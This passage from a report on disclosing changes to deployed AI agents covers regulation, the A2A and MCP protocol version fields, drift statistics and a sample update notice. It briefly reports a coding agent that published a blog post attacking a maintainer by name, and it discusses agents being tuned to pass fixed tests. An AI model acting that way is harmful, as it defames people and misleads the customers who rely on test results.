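1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The tester would still have to tell one changed answer from ordinary variation, which might take many repetitions. Testers also need permission to use secret prompts, so the researchers pair their triggers with a safe harbour, which legally protects people who benchmark models in good faith for research, audits or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

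Providers have reasons to resist all of this. Clear thresholds would cost money to monitor, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to adjust a model quickly. A long reporting period would preserve more of that freedom but make the disclosure less useful. If a provider had 30 days to log a change, the purchasing agent's two bad experiences would be weeks old before anyone could look up the cause.

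### What the law asks for

According to Abraham and Bucknall, the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require providers of general-purpose models to document their models, monitor them after release and report updates. Some duties depend on whether there has been a "substantial modification" or "material change", but the rules rarely specify how much a model's behaviour must change to qualify.

The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include one number, an indicative threshold for substantial modification that is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. Computing power is easier to measure than behaviour, but it is a poor guide to what a counterpart will notice. The edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" required no training, while a long training run might improve a model's chemistry without changing how it interacts with others. Abraham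 and Bucknall note that the guidelines don't address many changes to the software around a model, the category that includes most of the wrapper changes in Claude Code and Grok.

Some providers publicly classify their model changes. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page on the company's legal site, lists version 3.0 as a "base model", version 3.1 as an "update" and version 3.5 as a "model version", with a release date for each. Mistral therefore considers the change to 3.5 different in kind from the change to 3.1. The list doesn't describe how either change affected behaviour, which an operator would need to know to decide what to test.

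Other rules apply to the organisation that uses a model. In New York City, for example, employers that use AI tools in hiring must have an outside auditor check them for bias. The rule, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and lets employers rely on each audit for up to a year. Facchini argues that this kind of rule assumes a stable system. The employer is responsible for the audit, but the provider decides when the model changes, and none of the notice periods he found lasts a year. An employer's audit could therefore still be valid after the provider has replaced the model that was audited.

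Facchini proposes that providers' models be audited again whenever they change instead of on a fixed schedule, that providers be required to announce those changes, and that every API response identify the model version that produced it. The last proposal would help operators most directly, because in the cases he examined, providers disclosed model changes only on their websites, and a program that read only the API responses couldn't detect them. If every response had included the version, the packaging firm's software could have detected the new model at the first quote.

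Abraham and Bucknall also note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices have formal rules for disclosing changes and re-evaluating products. They argue only that a fast-moving industry can operate under such rules, not that AI carries the same risks. But those industries mostly change a product in distinct steps, whereas a coding agent retrained every five hours would need rules that cover a series of changes at once.

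### Who finds out, and when

Suppose the packaging firm's sales agent had requested gemini-3.7-flash. On October 8, 2026, Google would have begun answering its requests with a different model and recorded the switch in its public change log. Someone at the firm could have read the log that day, but the purchasing agent would have had no reason to look, because it doesn't know which model its supplier uses.

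If the sales agent had used the alias gemini-flash-latest, the firm should have received an email two weeks before the model changed, or an email and several months to prepare if the agent had used a retiring OpenAI model. Both providers inform their own customers, but these policies don't require the customers to inform anyone else.

The legal duties that Abraham and Bucknall and Facchini describe don't fill this gap. Documentation and audits can help a regulator decide whether a provider or an employer has met its obligations, but they don't notify the people and agents who deal with a changed system. Even the component trigger, which would produce the fastest disclosure of the three, would only add an entry to a provider's log. It also applies most naturally to companies that serve models, so if the packaging firm rewrote its own agent's instructions, the provider might have nothing to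 report.

Only the packaging firm could work out which customers a model change affects, because it can read the provider's notices, knows which model its agent requests and keeps a list of its customers. It could have told the purchasing agent about the new model on Monday night, provided that it knew about the change and both agents had an agreed way to send and read such a message.

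## What an update notice between agents would need to contain

The packaging firm could have emailed its customers on Monday night, but a purchasing agent that places orders on its own needs a notice that software can read and check. The two protocols agents use most often have no standard update notice, although both include version numbers.

### Version fields in today's protocols

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent hand work to another, in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Each agent has a standard web address for its agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, its skills and the ways to reach it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every card to include "The version of the agent", for example 1.0.0. The specification doesn't define which changes call for a new number, and the card has no field for the model.

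This is partly by design, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a caller doesn't see its model, memory, tools or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). specification.website's guide, *A2A agent cards*, advises operators to raise the version when an agent's skills, addresses or capabilities change. None of these changed when the provider replaced the sales agent's model, so the packaging firm could have followed the advice and kept the old number. The shorter card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* also requires a version but doesn't define it any more precisely.

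An operator can sign its card, which proves where the card came from and that nobody has altered it. But it could sign the same card before and after changing the model. Many organisations also don't yet publish a readable card. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, but a client following the standard could read the cards of only ten.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. A tool's listing gives its name, a description and the format of its inputs. Since the revision announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client can choose which kinds of change it receives notifications about, such as a new list of tools. If the packaging firm offered a tool called "get a quote", replacing the model behind it would not change the listing or trigger a notification.

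An MCP server can also attach its own name and version to every response. However, according to the draft schema of the Model Context Protocol, nobody verifies them and clients shouldn't change their behaviour because of them. This is sensible, since anyone can invent a name and version, but it means that a purchasing agent that ordered fewer boxes because of a new version number would be going against the specification.

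### Reliability with evidence and an expiry date

Mittal points out that both protocols describe how to call an agent but not how often it succeeds. Mittal's proposed Trust Layer adds optional fields to the agent card or tool listing. In Mittal's example, an agent that summarises legal clauses publishes a reliability of about 0.91, along with the benchmark used to measure it and the benchmark's size and date. The agent also publishes a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, its model version (v3.2) and an expiry date 30 days away.

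The evidence is the most important of these fields, because anyone can publish a number. The size of the test also matters, because a score of 0.91 has a margin of error of about six percentage points if it comes from 100 tasks and about two if it comes from 1,000.

A cautious customer can first send the agent a task whose answer the customer already knows. It can also rely on an attestation, here a signed report from an independent evaluator. Mittal wants evaluators to work like notaries, publishing the benchmark, the random seed and the full transcript in a log that nobody can edit, so that others could repeat the test. Evaluators could also post a bond, which would go to a harmed customer if a repeated test showed that they had inflated a result. Mittal accepts that a bribed evaluator could still profit for a while, and that the log wouldn't reveal a biased choice of tests.

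The argument for this design is economic. Honest advertising is more profitable for an unreliable agent when the checks add more to the cost of passing as reliable than the agent gains by passing. Mittal proves this for a simple market and illustrates it with a simulation in which agents succeed either 55 or 92 per cent of the time. When agents could claim anything, average reliability soon fell to 55 per cent. When the added cost was one and a half times the gain, average reliability stayed near 92 per cent. But Mittal chose these figures and the simulation used no language models, so the design remains untested.

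The Trust Layer cancels all earlier evidence when the version changes, so an operator would lose its record by reporting an update but keep it by staying quiet. A notice with fresh test results for both versions would reduce this penalty, because customers could see how much of the old record still applied.

### Which part of the agent changed

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reputation system for the people and AI agents that contribute to open-source software. For agents, it would distinguish the model family, deployed version, wrapper and operator. Otherwise a trustworthy operator could get the blame for somebody else's risky wrapper, or several versions of a fast-changing agent could share one score.

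The revised paper describes a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent built with OpenClaw published a blog post attacking a software maintainer by name after the maintainer rejected its poor contribution. The fault might lie with the model, the OpenClaw software or the instructions from whoever ran the agent. Maintainers would have reason to be wary of a different set of future contributors in each case.

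The same distinction would help the purchasing agent decide which evidence to trust less. It should doubt its record of how the sales agent quotes prices after a change of model, and its record of how the packaging firm handles refunds after a change of owner.

Kalu and colleagues haven't tested any of this yet, but they plan to study whether their scores predict security problems. They assume a reliable way to identify agents, which doesn't exist. They also expect contributors to try to game the scores.

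### Tests before the switch

A notice can describe a change only if somebody has measured it. Chishti and colleagues propose that operators measure changes themselves before adopting a new model. The operator writes a production contract, a list of measurable rules for how the model must behave. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and sets up a compatibility gate that blocks the new model if any group falls short. For a coding assistant, the gate might require that more than 95 per cent of database programs work, that every structured reply has the right format and that no program has a security fault.

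The groups matter because one overall score can hide a serious failure. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for logins and database queries stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. They ran the trial by hand and chose their thresholds by intuition, and no gate blocked a real update.

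Thresholds are hard to set because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the packaging firm's gate requires the new model to hold its price in at least 95 of 100 test quotes. A model that holds its price 96 per cent of the time would fail this test about one time in five, and a model that holds it only 92 per cent of the time would pass almost one time in five. More tests would reduce both errors but cost more.

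A gate also needs a fixed model version to fall back on. If the firm requests its model through an alias, customers may be dealing with the new model before the firm has run any tests.

For the size of a change, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a simple drift statistic,

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome that a version chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests on which the two versions choose differently. Suppose the old and new sales agents each accept 100 of 200 test offers, but 30 offers that the old one accepted are now refused and 30 that it refused are now accepted. The acceptance rate hasn't moved, yet D is 30 per cent.

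Abbas and colleagues state that a high D isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting old mistakes. They also state that D misses changes within one type of outcome. If both versions make a counter-offer, D doesn't register the difference even if the new price is twice as high, so the operator has to score the content separately.

The formula also assumes that each version always makes the same choice. If a version accepts a certain offer 90 per cent of the time, two runs of it will disagree about that offer 18 per cent of the time. An operator should therefore run the old version twice and publish the rate of disagreement between the runs next to D. The paper contains no experiment, so nobody knows what value of D should worry a customer.

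Because an operator or provider can tune an agent to pass a fixed set of tests, Abbas and colleagues recommend adding new tests at every update. Mittal suggests that the customer can also add a few of its own.

### A sample notice

The table shows the notice the packaging firm might have sent if it had known about the new model four weeks ahead. The figures are invented. In this scenario, the firm had already found in its own tests that the model misread "keep quotes current", and had corrected that line.

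| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The firm's sales agent, with the same name and address |
| What changes | Model: snapshot A to snapshot B. Instructions: one line. Tools and memory: no change |
| Who is making the change | The packaging firm, because its provider is retiring A |
| When | June 15, 22:00 UTC (notice sent May 18) |
| Different outcome on 200 test requests | 15% between A and B, 4% between two runs of A |
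| Price held for two days | A: 198 of 200 quotes. B: 197 of 200 |
| Warning of low stock before an order | A: 194 of 200 orders. B: 141 of 200 |
| Cooperation in 100 repeated prisoner's dilemmas | A: 71%. B: 66% |
| Commitments that still bind | All open quotes and accepted orders, and the two-day price hold until December 31 |
| Habits that customers should no longer rely on | Low-stock warnings. Ask for a stock check instead |
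| How to verify | The firm's signature, an independent tester's report with transcripts, and trial orders with B from June 1 |
| Who is liable | The packaging firm, whatever the cause, with a named contact |
| Test results expire | July 15, or at the next change |

With this notice, the purchasing agent could have asked for a stock check before it ordered 4,000 boxes. The firm would find it hardest to know that low-stock warnings belonged in the table, since they were never in the contract. It could look for such behavior by running old customer requests through both versions, or by asking customers to list what they rely on.

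The operator's software should fill in a notice with fixed fields, because an agent may leave out important facts when it describes itself. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave agents a file with facts such as their name, their predecessor and their mission. The agents named their predecessor in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one of 48 when asked for four sentences about who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up, naming the wanted fields in the request raised the number of answers with all three chosen facts from none to seven out of eight.

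**Commitments.** Zhao and Zhao also keep an agent's lasting commitments, and rules about who may change them, in a file separate from the model. This would suit the packaging firm, because its promises to customers shouldn't depend on which model it uses. But a model may still break a promise it can recite, and Zhao and Zhao didn't replace the model of a running agent. The firm would do better to have its control code block any higher price while an earlier quote is still open.

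An operator could use a notice to excuse failures it should have prevented. The sample notice removes most of the benefit of doing so by making the operator liable for a broken commitment whatever the cause. If the provider is partly to blame, the operator can take that up with the provider. A notice sent only after the failure deserves less weight, since a dishonest operator could easily write one then.

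**Verification.** Kalu and colleagues mention signed records of a model's origin and deployment. This kind of attestation concerns software, and at best it could prove that snapshot B handled a particular order, not how B will behave. The model that raised its price after three hours was a genuine release, and a perfect attestation would have confirmed that. The independent tester's report does cover behaviour, but only in the tests and for the version tested. A customer needs both to know that the model answering its messages is the one that was tested. For a closed model, the provider would have to supply the attestation, because the firm can't inspect the weights.

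The firm may not want competitors to know which model it uses, so the sample notice calls the models only "A" and "B". The tester could check the real names in confidence. But without the names, customers couldn't look up the provider's announcements or learn from other agents that use B. The firm may also need the provider's permission to publish the scores, since many providers restrict benchmarking.

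A notice could also help customers exploit the agent. If it revealed that B usually lowers its price after a third refusal, customers would refuse three times. The firm should therefore publish how reliably the agent keeps its promises and leave out how it bargains. The cooperation score is a borderline case because it might show customers how often they can take advantage of B. Kalu and colleagues would show reputation scores only to those who need them, and the firm could likewise send the game results only to established customers. A determined customer could still find B's weaknesses by trial and error.

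A2A already has a place for such a notice. An agent card can list extensions to the protocol, each identified by a web address, and a client can ask to use one in its messages. The specification doesn't define an extension for updates, but agents could agree on one. If the firm marked it as optional, older clients would ignore it and miss the notice. If the firm required it, clients that didn't support it would get an error and couldn't place orders.

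Customers may also receive more notices than they can use. If a company had 40 suppliers and each updated its agent as often as OpenAI updated chat-latest, the company would get about 320 notices a year. Software can read that many, but rechecking a supplier after each one would be expensive. Suppliers could send an immediate notice when a commitment or a tested habit changes, and put everything else in a monthly summary. Customers could choose what to receive, as MCP clients already do with changes to tool lists.

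### Fixed versions and advance warning

A customer might prefer that the agent not change during the contract. The packaging firm could promise this by pinning the model, which means requesting the same dated snapshot throughout. But it can't promise the snapshot for longer than the provider offers it. If the provider gave 60 days' notice of the snapshot's retirement and the firm needed 30 of them to test a replacement, its own customers would get only 30 days' warning.

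An operator's contract with its customers should cover what happens when the provider retires the model. It could set a minimum warning period, let customers try both versions for two weeks, and allow them to leave without penalty if the new version fails their tests. The disclosure rules for providers don't require operators to warn their customers, so a contract is the most direct way to create that duty.

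MCP gives longer warning. Its July announcement guarantees at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and dropping it from the protocol. Providers are unlikely to match this for models, because an old model takes up expensive hardware, whereas an old protocol feature mostly needs maintenance. The delay proposed in ERC-8172 would cover only changes to an agent's registry entry.

Pinning also carries a safety risk, because a pinned model keeps its faults. If somebody found a way to make snapshot A reveal customers' addresses, the firm should replace it that day and explain afterwards. A contract needs an exception for such emergencies, with a deadline for the explanation so that the firm can't call every update an emergency. The contract should also list what the firm is pinning, since the snapshot is only one part of the agent.

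### Bounds on drift for agents that keep learning

A version number would be of little use for an agent like Composer, which could change every five hours. The operator could instead choose a dated reference version and promise to stay close to it. For the sales agent, it might promise that D, measured against the reference, will never be more than five percentage points above the disagreement between two runs of the reference, and that the agent will hold at least 98 per cent of its quotes for two days. The operator would report both figures every week and notify customers within a day if either broke its limit. It would also keep the reference version ready to restore.

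Each update has to be compared with the reference, not with the previous update, because small changes can add up, as they could have done in Composer's editing rate. If the operator relied on limiting the change in each update, it would have to keep each change below about 0.15 per cent to guarantee a total below 5 per cent over a week of 34 updates. A test with 200 requests can't measure a change that small, because one changed outcome is 0.5 per cent of the requests.

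Abbas and colleagues suggest making such bounds easier to keep by putting new facts and preferences into the agent's memory first, where the operator can correct or delete them. Only patterns that proved stable would go into the weights, less often and after regression tests, which check that earlier abilities still work. Changes to memory can alter behaviour too, so the weekly tests would have to run on the whole agent.

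Customers can also give older evidence less weight, without waiting for the operator to report anything. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared rating service called Cairn, in which the weight of every rating halves every three days. An agent can't renew its own score, because only new ratings from others count. In simulations, some agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, and Cairn detected 95 per cent of them before the run ended. An updated agent that had become worse in only one way would be harder to detect.

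Such fast forgetting is unfair to a stable agent with few customers. By Cairn's formula, an agent that received one perfect rating a day could never score above about 0.72 out of 1. A longer half-life would suit the packaging firm's old sales agent, and a short one would suit an agent that retrains every few hours. The operator's weekly drift reports could help a rating service choose the half-life.

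Chard and colleagues also found that when simulated agents refused to deal with any peer whose score was low, they stopped producing new ratings, and the system lost nearly all its ability to identify bad agents. If the sales agent went outside its bounds, the purchasing agent would therefore do better to keep placing small orders than to stop ordering.
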